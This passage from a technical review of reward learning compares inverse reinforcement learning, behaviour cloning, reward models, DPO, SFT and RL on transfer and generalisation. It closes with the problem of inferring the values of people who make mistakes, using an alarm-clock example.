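Comparisons can reveal different things from demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) classifies each source of data by the changes to a reward that it cannot detect, and each use of a reward by the changes that do not affect it. Data are sufficient for a use if none of the changes they cannot detect affects that use. Comparisons of whole trips from the hall to the dock cannot detect the shaping, because it adds 3 points to both trips. But comparing a clip of the move into the side room with a clip of the move from there to the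 dock can detect it, because the true reward predicts an even split and the second reward predicts that 73% of choices will favour the first clip.

### How different the environments have to be

Two environments that are enough to identify the reward in principle may not be enough with a finite number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two rooms, in which the expert prefers room 1. In one environment, the expert lands in room 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in one room changes it slightly. Because the expert's choices hardly matter, it acts almost at random, and a reward that is higher in room 0 fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent's action determines whether it stays in room 1, an agent trained on this reversed reward leaves.

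Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference between two environments as an angle θ between the sets of shaping terms that each leaves undetected. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to

e / sin²(θ/2),

where e is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times larger. They tested the idea on a grid with wind, using one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. A stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better both to a south wind and to a calm grid with rearranged controls.

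They guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics when the reward is learned in a single environment. With the usual entropy bonus, the constants in both guarantees grow exponentially with the effective horizon, so they can be enormous. These worst-case results could be too pessimistic for ordinary tasks. However, they also rest on the optimistic assumption that the expert is nearly optimal, and systematic human mistakes would add further ambiguity.

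### When a clone is enough

The exact reward matters much less if circumstances stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, the logarithm of the expert's policy is enough to compare any two policies. While the door is open, the 73% policy gives a log-probability reward of −0.31 for the door and −1.31 for the side room. The gap is 1, as it is under the true reward. A clone is therefore enough to calculate how much a robot loses by always using the side room.

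This result assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and gives every action some probability. It also requires an accurate clone, and the log-probability of a rare action is hard to estimate. When these conditions hold, there is one less reason to use IRL, since a company can rank delivery policies for its present warehouse without knowing which of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour is the true one.

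The company needs to know this before it rebuilds the warehouse. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, when Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of past behaviour can fail when officials use it to predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. The researchers could learn little from past behaviour alone about how people would respond to a tax cut, so they estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol benefited most citizens, increased tax revenue and helped the climate.

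Economists doing such studies have to resolve the ambiguity, and they often do so by assumption, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This selects one reward from the family, but the observed behaviour can't confirm the choice, and a wrong choice can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change.

### Altered mazes and disabled ants

Fu and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by restricting the reward to depend on the state alone. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a discriminator in turn, as GAIL does. Unlike GAIL, it aims to leave behind a reward that works in new environments, so its discriminator calculates the output as

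D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) ), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The current policy supplies π, and training adjusts g and h. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward the robot for pushing a door. The shaping goes into h, which engineers discard after training. If the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a technical condition, and the expert's own reward depends only on the state, then g is the true reward plus a constant. Requiring a state-only reward excludes any preference about actions that the state doesn't record, such as a dislike of hard braking.

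In one test, the researchers learned a reward in a simple maze and then trained a new policy after moving a wall, so that the path to the goal ran along the opposite side. In another, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and reused it after disabling two of the legs, so the ant needed a different gait. Rewards that depended only on the state led to good behaviour in both tests. AIRL rewards that also depended on the action tended to make the agent mimic its old behaviour, and GAIL failed to adapt.

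Later work found this success fragile. In the maze test of *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards learned with the RL algorithm PPO transferred well and those learned with SAC transferred poorly, regardless of which of the two trained the new policy. Transfer can thus depend on the algorithm used to learn the reward, as well as on the data and the form of the reward. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a variant that could not relearn a gait for the ant in one set-up, and suggests that the leg lengths in the original test may have made relearning easier.

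### Changing one feature at a time

A wall or a missing leg changes the dynamics, but a household robot will also meet objects of other colours, shapes and numbers. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built eight tasks in a two-dimensional world where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks. In one task it gathers all blocks that match the colour of a marked region, and in another it arranges the blocks in a line. People demonstrated each task from a single fixed starting arrangement. The tests then changed the following features, where the task allowed it:

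- small shifts of up to 5% in the positions of the robot and the objects
- the whole layout
- the colours of the blocks
- their shapes
- their number
- friction and motor strength
- all applicable features at once

A score of 1 means perfect performance and 0 means doing no better than a robot that stands still. Toyer and colleagues found that both BC and GAIL overfitted badly to the demonstrated arrangement, especially when the positions or colours changed a lot. Training one network on several tasks, randomly altering the training images and changing the camera view sometimes helped with small changes, but none of these was enough when the new arrangement required substantially different behaviour.

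These results don't show that a reward would have transferred better, because neither method learned a reward in one arrangement and optimised it afresh in another. The benchmark also contains an ambiguity that the theorems about shaping don't address. If every demonstration shows a red square moving to a corner, the person might want red things, squares or any block in the corner. A reward network could learn the wrong feature as easily as a policy network. Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements from which a human observer could work out the goal, but the networks had only a handful of demonstrations and lacked the lifetime of experience that people use to make that inference.

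### Tests from 2026

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared cloning with IRL in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, either from one environment or from a set of ten. The paper reports the worst loss across 1,000 environments with new dynamics. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training environments, while in the "arbitrary" sets some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

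| Method | Training environments | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| RIME (one policy for all dynamics) | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative | Ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, IRL transferred worse than cloning, despite having an advantage. The researchers optimised its reward afresh for each new environment but left the cloned policy unchanged. A likely reason is that optimisation acts on every part of a reward, including the parts that the demonstrations left undetermined. The cloned policy repeats the behaviour it learned, some of which still works.

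IRL gained far more from varied environments than from learning a reward. On the uniform sets, its loss fell from 18.2 to 3.2 with the same number of demonstrations. Choosing the environments well helped further on the arbitrary sets. For each new demonstration, the last method in the table picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal the most about the undetermined parts of the reward. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as IRL did with 100 when IRL took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze reveals that all the other cells are equally good, which is the kind of information that could not be learned when the door was open.

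These environments were small enough to solve exactly, but *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) tested larger control tasks, in which the learner had seen each goal and each type of dynamics before, but never together. It learns one representation of the goal and another of the dynamics, and builds the reward from both. On four simulated bodies, it reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return in the new combinations. A version that used a single representation for both reached only 27% on the simulated ant.

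However, the learner received 20% of the states from one expert run in the new combination, along with labels for the goal, the dynamics and the stage of the task. On the simulated cheetah, it reached 95% of the expert's return with these states, 53% with half as many and 4% with none. A rival method that matches the expert's behaviour without learning an explicit reward reached 88% to 90% with the same states. The gap was larger in simulated care tasks such as feeding, where Gui and colleagues' method succeeded 62% of the time and the rival 31%.

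### Policies that take the goal as an input

Ng and Russell's argument compares a reward with a policy for one task in one place. But a network can also be trained by cloning on many tasks, with the goal or an instruction and a description of the surroundings as inputs. In the warehouse, such a network would receive the dock's position and the floor plan, and would output a direction for each cell. If it had learned how routes depend on these inputs, it could give directions to docks that appear in no demonstration. Language models that follow unfamiliar instructions are the best-known example of this kind of transfer.

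In the locked-door example, both approaches need some demonstrations of people going round when the door is locked. A cloned policy that can see the lock will learn from these to go round, and IRL needs them to rule out the misleading reward. This weakens the case for relying on IRL for transfer, because a reward learned from less varied demonstrations may also be wrong.

When a change falls outside the demonstrations, a planner with the right reward and an accurate model of the new dynamics can still work out what to do. A policy has to extrapolate, and the multitask networks in the MAGICAL tests did this poorly when the change was large. RIME, which learned one policy from experts in several environments, came close to IRL on Villin and colleagues' uniform sets, with a loss of 4.9 against 3.2. On the arbitrary sets, its loss was nearly twice that of the best IRL method. The comparison gave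 IRL an advantage, since its policies were optimised for each new environment while RIME had to use one policy for all of them. A policy with the dynamics as an input might have done better.

A company might also prefer such a policy because it can act at once in a new environment, whereas IRL requires a new round of planning or RL. Villin and colleagues suggest combining the two by training a policy as part of IRL that takes the dynamics as an input, so that the algorithm no longer has to solve each environment separately.

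## Language models: reward models against direct training on answers

Language models let researchers remove most of the differences that confound comparisons of the two methods on robots. The dynamics of text are known, so neither method can gain from a better simulator, and policies and reward models can share the same network design and the same human preference comparisons. Under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on these comparisons produces the same policy as first training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. Yet Swamy and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always used a reward model.

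### The same comparisons, used in two ways

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues tested whether training with a reward model works better than training directly on answers. They used open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They first trained each model on written summaries with SFT, then used about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries in two ways.

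The direct way was DPO. The indirect way had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model.
2. Let the policy write 25 summaries of each post.
3. Rank them with the reward model, and keep the best and the worst as a new pair.
4. Train the policy on the new pairs with DPO.

RLHF normally uses an algorithm other than DPO for the last step. The researchers used DPO with the same settings throughout, so a better optimiser can't explain a difference in the results.

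GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 test posts. The policy trained through the reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than the one trained with DPO, and the gap stayed roughly the same when both methods had only a fraction of the comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. A second pass of DPO over that data with the same number of training steps helped less.

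A policy might have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly without becoming better at the task. The researchers therefore also scored policies by the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the human comparisons with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The extra round with the reward model improved this score too.

### Other explanations

Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO on a fixed dataset can fail to keep the policy near its starting model unless the comparisons cover a wide range of answers. This probably accounts for some of the usual gap between DPO and training with a reward model. But Swamy and colleagues used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model in both methods, and they cite earlier experiments in which adding the missing penalty to DPO didn't close the gap completely.

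Another possibility is that the new pairs make optimisation easier without adding information, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier to solve even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the training set by generating pairs for additional posts, but the win rate hardly changed.

A reward model might also make better use of varied data. In a maze, a few comparisons that prefer a run reaching the dock to one that does not could be enough to learn the reward, while a policy has to learn the best direction in every cell. Swamy and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with a narrow dataset, in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. With this data, the reward model brought no clear advantage over DPO when training started from the SFT model, but it still improved the DPO policy when training started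 from that policy.

The researchers compared three judges built from the same network: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probabilities served as the score, and a DPO policy scored relative to its starting model. The ordinary reward model predicted new human comparisons best and the DPO policy worst. The order was the same in best-of-N tests, where a policy writes N answers and the judge picks one. Others had suggested that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the reward model was already better on familiar kinds of answers.

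### Testing whether the reward is simpler

Swamy and colleagues favour their own hypothesis that the reward is simpler than the policy and so takes less data to learn. They could test several of its predictions.

If judging a summary is simple, a small network should be able to do it. In best-of-N tests, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

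The advantage should also shrink when there is little to plan. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries of at most five tokens, using GPT-4o to supply the comparisons. Choosing the first word of such a short summary requires almost no planning. Training with the reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most.

Finally, the advantage of using a reward model should disappear if the reward is as complicated as the policy. To test this, the researchers used as the reward ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. A perfect reward model would have to encode the reference for every post, and a policy that encoded the same references could output them. The reward model did not improve the score. A second pass of ordinary DPO improved it slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the maximum.

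These tests are more informative than another result favouring RLHF would have been, because the hypothesis could have failed them. But the last two changed more than the relative complexity of reward and policy. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and Song and colleagues' explanation would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a network that can't memorise thousands of references scores summaries inaccurately, so we wouldn't expect training against its scores to help, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

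The hypothesis predicts no gap with unlimited comparisons, so Swamy and colleagues infer from the constant gap of 10 to 12 points that summarisation needs far more data than they had. They may be right, but a shrinking gap would also have fitted the hypothesis, so the constant gap supports it only weakly.

All these experiments used short summaries and models that are small by current standards. GPT-4o judged most of the results and, in two tests, also produced the training comparisons. The experiments with small reward models tested them only on choosing among finished answers. These experiments did not use them to train a policy, which is more demanding because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

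### Judging without being able to write

The difference between the three judges may have another cause. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares an explicit reward model, which has its own output layer for the score, with an implicit one, which scores an answer by how much training has raised its log-probability. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so a need to learn both does not explain the weakness of implicit reward models.

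To score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one, an implicit reward model needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most

exp(δ / β),

where β is the usual constant in DPO. With δ = β, the factor is about 2.7. If the starting model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank all answers correctly while still solving it fewer than three times in a billion.

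They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is NP-hard. A Pythia model with a billion parameters learned from pairs of cycles, one valid and one invalid. On new pairs, the implicit reward model picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. When asked to write a cycle, the implicit reward model produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training data.

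This is a clear generation-verification gap within one network. A policy trained on comparisons can learn to rank answers almost perfectly and remain useless at producing them. A reward model would not immediately solve this, because RL also needs the policy to find a valid cycle occasionally.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their dependence on exact words. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. Raising the score of one answer therefore tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases. To raise an answer's score, an implicit reward model has to raise the probability of that answer's particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

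In one test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In more realistic tests with six models of one to eight billion parameters, explicit reward models again did better on answers that were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But after training on general conversations, implicit reward models did as well or better at judging mathematics and code.

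Dependence on exact words could explain why Swamy and colleagues' policies were worse judges. It also fits the ROUGE-L result, since ROUGE-L rewards exact words and a judge sensitive to them is at no disadvantage. If so, a separate reward model helps because it represents preferences in a form that generalises well, which could be true even if specifying what to do were no simpler than specifying how to do it. This account doesn't explain why small reward models did as well as large ones.

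### Learning from demonstrations and from scored attempts

For demonstrations, the fair comparison is between SFT and IRL on the same written answers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) makes this comparison. It adapts a method that learns a Q-function, as the Obsidian team's agent did in Minecraft, into an extension of the SFT loss that links the values of successive tokens. This method had advantages over SFT, especially in keeping answers varied while doing well on the task. Some advantages remained even without newly generated answers, so practice on such answers can't explain the whole benefit. But a Q-function is equivalent to a policy, so the result supports training on whole sequences more than it supports learning a simple, separate reward.

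Swamy and colleagues cite this work and three other methods that beat ordinary SFT. One of them, self-play fine-tuning, matches SFT on average when its loss is linear, so its gains must depend on other choices, such as a nonlinear loss.

In many other comparisons, the reward-based method uses scores for the model's own attempts, while SFT does not. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference for a model that can use up to H tokens on each problem. It compares a "verifier-free" method, which learns from n correct solutions by an expert, with a "verifier-based" method, which learns from n scored attempts by the model itself and no expert solutions.

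An attempt earns 0 for each token until it reaches the correct answer and 1 for each token after that. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the answer after 400 earns about 600 points. The expert's solutions are always correct, but some take much longer than others. If σ measures how much the score varies with the choice of tokens, then for some experts every verifier-free method falls short by at least the order of

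σ / √n.

When solutions differ greatly in length, σ can grow in proportion to H, which makes the shortfall H/√n. A simple verifier-based method falls short by at most the order of

H · log|R| / (c · n),

where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and c is the chance that the starting model makes an attempt well above its own average. With H and n both at 10,000, and ignoring the other factors, the shortfalls are 100 points for copying and one point for the verifier-based method. Quadrupling the data would halve the first and quarter the second.

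The proof uses a cautious learner that keeps every reward that fits the scores well and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Joshi and colleagues' learner hedges between rewards in a similar way. They also reached a rate of 1/n, using demonstrations alone, but for an expert who earns the full reward. Here the expert wastes tokens, and a learner that only copies the expert has no scores to show which solutions waste the most.

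Setlur and colleagues' theorem shows the value of a different source of information, since scored attempts reveal failures and slow solutions as well as good ones. It does not assume that judging is easier to learn than solving, but it does require a starting model that sometimes does well. If c is close to zero, the model produces almost no good attempts to reinforce, while an expert could still demonstrate one.

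Experiments on the MATH benchmark used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example joined several wrong solutions to a right one, so that the model would learn to revise its work. The verifier-based method drew several solutions from the model and used a trained verifier to choose among them. It was about eight times as token-efficient as SFT at a fixed amount of data, and about six times as data-efficient at a fixed number of tokens.

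Some of that advantage may arise because the SFT examples also taught the model to write wrong solutions. The verifier also stayed in use after training, unlike the reward model in RLHF. SFT did better than the verifier-based method on problems whose solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes. Li and colleagues cite the theory as a reason for giving their robot a separate verifier, since good demonstrations also vary for doors that look alike.

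### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known comparison between the two kinds of training is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which tested an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through real streets. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

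During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and directions used compass points such as "north". In some tests, the three cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, or directions used words such as "left". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the route to other cities. All models started from the same SFT checkpoint and were then trained with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives success rates, except for navigation with new direction words, where it gives the accuracy of each step.

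| Test | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

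SFT made the model worse in every test, while RL improved it in every one, although the gains with new card values were small. A program that checked the answers supplied the reward, so the experiment didn't involve learning a reward. The program also returned a description of any error, and the model could then try again. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the success rate with new card values by 6.0 points when Chu and colleagues allowed ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points when they allowed one.

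RL also depended on SFT. Without it, the model gave long, rambling answers that the checker could not score, and RL made no progress. But after too much SFT, the model was so fixed on the old rules that RL could not restore its ability to follow new ones.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training prompts caused much of the failure. If every prompt says that a jack counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on prompts that always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model never succeeded when the prompt replaced the words with numbers. When the researchers gave it the new prompt but still accepted the old words, it succeeded 93% of the time, which shows that it could still solve the puzzle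 but was ignoring the new instructions.

They then changed the SFT data in two ways. They varied the prompts, such as by giving the four commands random names in each example, and they added written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Commands as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Card game, values 11, 12 and 13 |
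|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, chains of thought | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts solved the problem with renamed commands but hardly helped with Chu and colleagues' card values, which needed chains of thought. With both varied prompts and chains of thought, SFT beat RL in all four columns. Across all tests and both models, RL did better only in a five-card version of the game with a Llama model, succeeding 37% of the time compared with 23% for SFT.

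This is good evidence that copying doesn't have to produce memorisation, but it doesn't show that copying people works better than RL. The reward had already shaped the demonstrations, because the researchers took the chains of thought from another Qwen model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and kept only the answers that a checker accepted. The RL baseline was also weak in places, with the Llama model reaching only 43% on Sokoban even under the training conditions.

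Results from 2026 also support the view that data matter more than the name of the method. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long chains of thought and found that performance on other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and improved. Unfinished training can therefore look like a failure to generalise. Verified reasoning in the training data improved performance across subjects, while low-quality solutions reduced it. Training on long chains of thought also made the models less safe, so good generalisation in reasoning doesn't guarantee good generalisation elsewhere. For models that also process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between RL and SFT by filtering the training data.

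Other researchers have changed the SFT loss instead. Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that SFT's average update equals that of an RL method that samples the model's own answers and gives a reward of

1 / π(y | x)

for reproducing the demonstrated answer y, and zero for anything else. If the model would write y once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1,000. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards the demonstrations that the model finds least natural. Wu and colleagues reweight the loss to correct this and report better generalisation. Another 2025 method, proximal supervised fine-tuning, limits how far one update can move the model, as the RL algorithm PPO does. Both borrow part of RL's mathematics without learning a reward.

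### How much credit belongs to on-policy data?

In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, the policy that learned through a reward model was also the only one that trained on its own answers. Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such on-policy data is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues reply that sampling answers from the policy adds no new human judgements, and that an algorithm with enough computing power could find the best policy from the reward model without sampling.

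This reply shows that on-policy data isn't necessary in principle, but a real optimiser may still need it. The original comparisons provide little information about the answers a policy starts to write after training has changed it. In the experiment with narrow data, the SFT model had written the compared summaries, and DPO matched the first round of reward-model training. The reward model helped again when it labelled new summaries from the updated policy. Increasing the number of posts doesn't test this explanation, because it changes the amount of data but not the source of the answers.

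Studies of forgetting also attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lin and colleagues, found that models forget more of their old abilities after SFT than after RL. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives, so the model tends to stay closer to its original policy. Huan and colleagues (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved other abilities, while SFT on mathematics often damaged abilities unrelated to reasoning.

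Lin and colleagues tried to repair SFT with two penalties for moving away from the original model. The penalties helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and they sometimes reduced performance on the original task or on harder versions of it. This suggests that staying close to the original model is not all that matters.

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers without a reward model. The student writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) found that on-policy distillation gave a small model better results than RL, with about a tenth of the computing time.

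The teacher's log-probabilities are formally a reward, but only in the sense that any policy's are, and using them doesn't require finding a simpler description of the task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the teacher scores every token, whereas a checker gives one score at the end. The method also requires a stronger model as the teacher, so it can't explain how the strongest model acquired its abilities.

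Some models improve when RL gives them random rewards, according to Shao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026). Random rewards contain no information about the task, so an improvement after RL doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

However, on-policy data can't fully explain Swamy and colleagues' results. In the best-of-N tests, all three judges chose among answers from the same policies, and the ordinary reward model chose best. The main result plausibly arises because on-policy data provides more relevant answers to compare and a separate reward model judges them more accurately. An experiment could measure the two effects by training policies on identical new samples, labelled once by a reward model and once by the DPO policy's own probabilities.

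### When judging is difficult too

The gap between judging an answer and producing one varies by task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering whose answers are expressions such as equations or matrices, with and without the options. Removing the options lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of a large Qwen3 model from 69.3% to 55.6%. Recognising the right answer was therefore easier than producing it, but the difference was far smaller than with Hamiltonian cycles. Some of the difference also comes from lucky guesses and hints in the options.

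Checking such an answer can be hard even for a program that has the correct one, because equal expressions can look different. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a standard rule-based checker disagreed with o3 about whether an answer was correct. Human labels showed o3 was right in 94% of them. A short program was therefore not an adequate reward here, even though the task had a definite right answer.

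They also trained language models as judges that reason before giving a verdict. A judge trained on-policy led to better policies than a larger model that was only given instructions or judges trained on off-policy data.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues studied judges that choose the one fully correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. They trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and removed one part of the training at a time. On-policy training mattered most for the smallest judges, and written reasoning before the verdict mattered most for the largest. The reasoning was especially important when the wrong programs closely resembled the right one, passing at least 70% of the tests.

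Swamy and colleagues used a much smaller reward model for summaries without any loss, but a judge looking for a subtle bug by reading a program must work out much of what the program does. If the judge can run the program, a test suite makes the judgement easy. The size of the generation-verification gap therefore depends on the judge's tools as well as the task.

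## Inferring values from people who make mistakes

In most of the earlier experiments, the expert was skilled, and the researchers had a written reward, a checker or a judge to score the result. The problem changes when the demonstrations come from an ordinary person and the aim is to find out what that person wants. Suppose Nora sets her alarm for six every evening, then switches it off every morning and stays in bed. An assistant trained to copy her would also set the alarm and switch it off. An assistant that knew what she wanted might move the alarm to the other side of the room, or it might stop setting it. Her behaviour is predictable, but it doesn't show which of these would help her.

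### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Researchers use "value learning" for projects of very different scope. Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, described two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner works out a person's very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might take steps the person would never have thought of. A narrow value learner learns more immediate aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

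Rohin Shah, who included Christiano's essays in a later series on value learning, uses "narrow" for any method that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, without expecting it to work in entirely new circumstances. Imitation is the simplest such method, so behaviour cloning counts as narrow value learning for Shah even if the network represents no aims. It is less clear that it counts for Christiano, because his definition concerns the aims the system learns. Nearly all work on IRL is narrow by Shah's definition, which would include the Google Maps reward.

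Christiano thinks the narrow approach could achieve more than it seems. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as understanding the world better and staying in control of the AI systems they use. A system could pursue these very ingeniously without first settling what a good future looks like. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and their conclusions could then serve as a better statement of their values. But he doubts this is enough in the long run, because a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can.

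An intermediate goal is also only useful in the right circumstances. Someone who wants dollars in order to buy things would lose interest if shops stopped accepting them. A system that had learned to pursue dollars would keep collecting them unless it had also learned something about what they are for.

### Four explanations of one alarm clock

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy:

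π = p(R).

The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. To find out what the person wants, a system has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the policy.

On a sensible account, Nora might value a morning run at 3, mostly because she feels better later in the day, and the extra time in bed at 2. Her planner counts immediate pleasures double. In the evening, both options lie in the future, so she prefers the run, 3 to 2, and sets the alarm. In the morning, the extra time in bed is immediate and counts as 4, so she stays there.

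Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy equally well. Applied to Nora, they look like this:

| Account | Alarm on | Alarm off | Get up | Stay in bed | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Plans ahead, but counts immediate pleasures double |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the same routine whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
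| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All four accounts predict what Nora does every day, but they imply different kinds of help. An assistant should get her out of bed if the sensible account is true, leave her routine alone if the greedy one is, and keep the alarm off but still make her get up if the anti-greedy one is. If the indifferent account is true, nothing the assistant does matters.

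The problem extends beyond these three pairs, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Demonstrations in sufficiently varied environments can remove most of the ambiguity about a perfect expert's reward, but they don't help here, because the result holds even with complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

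### Why the simplest explanation is not the true one

Scientists constantly face data that fit many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem, using Kolmogorov complexity K as the measure of simplicity. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, since a program can run the planner on the reward and read off the result:

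K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Each degenerate pair, in turn, needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The greedy account, for example, is the reward R_π from the earlier bound, with an instruction to take the highest-paying action. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together, the two inequalities mean that a degenerate pair is at most a small constant longer than any other pair that fits, including the sensible one.

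A preference for simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible account and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the description grows by a few characters and the predicted behaviour stays the same. But Nora's run is now worth −3 and her time in bed −2, so an assistant that used this account would keep her in bed.

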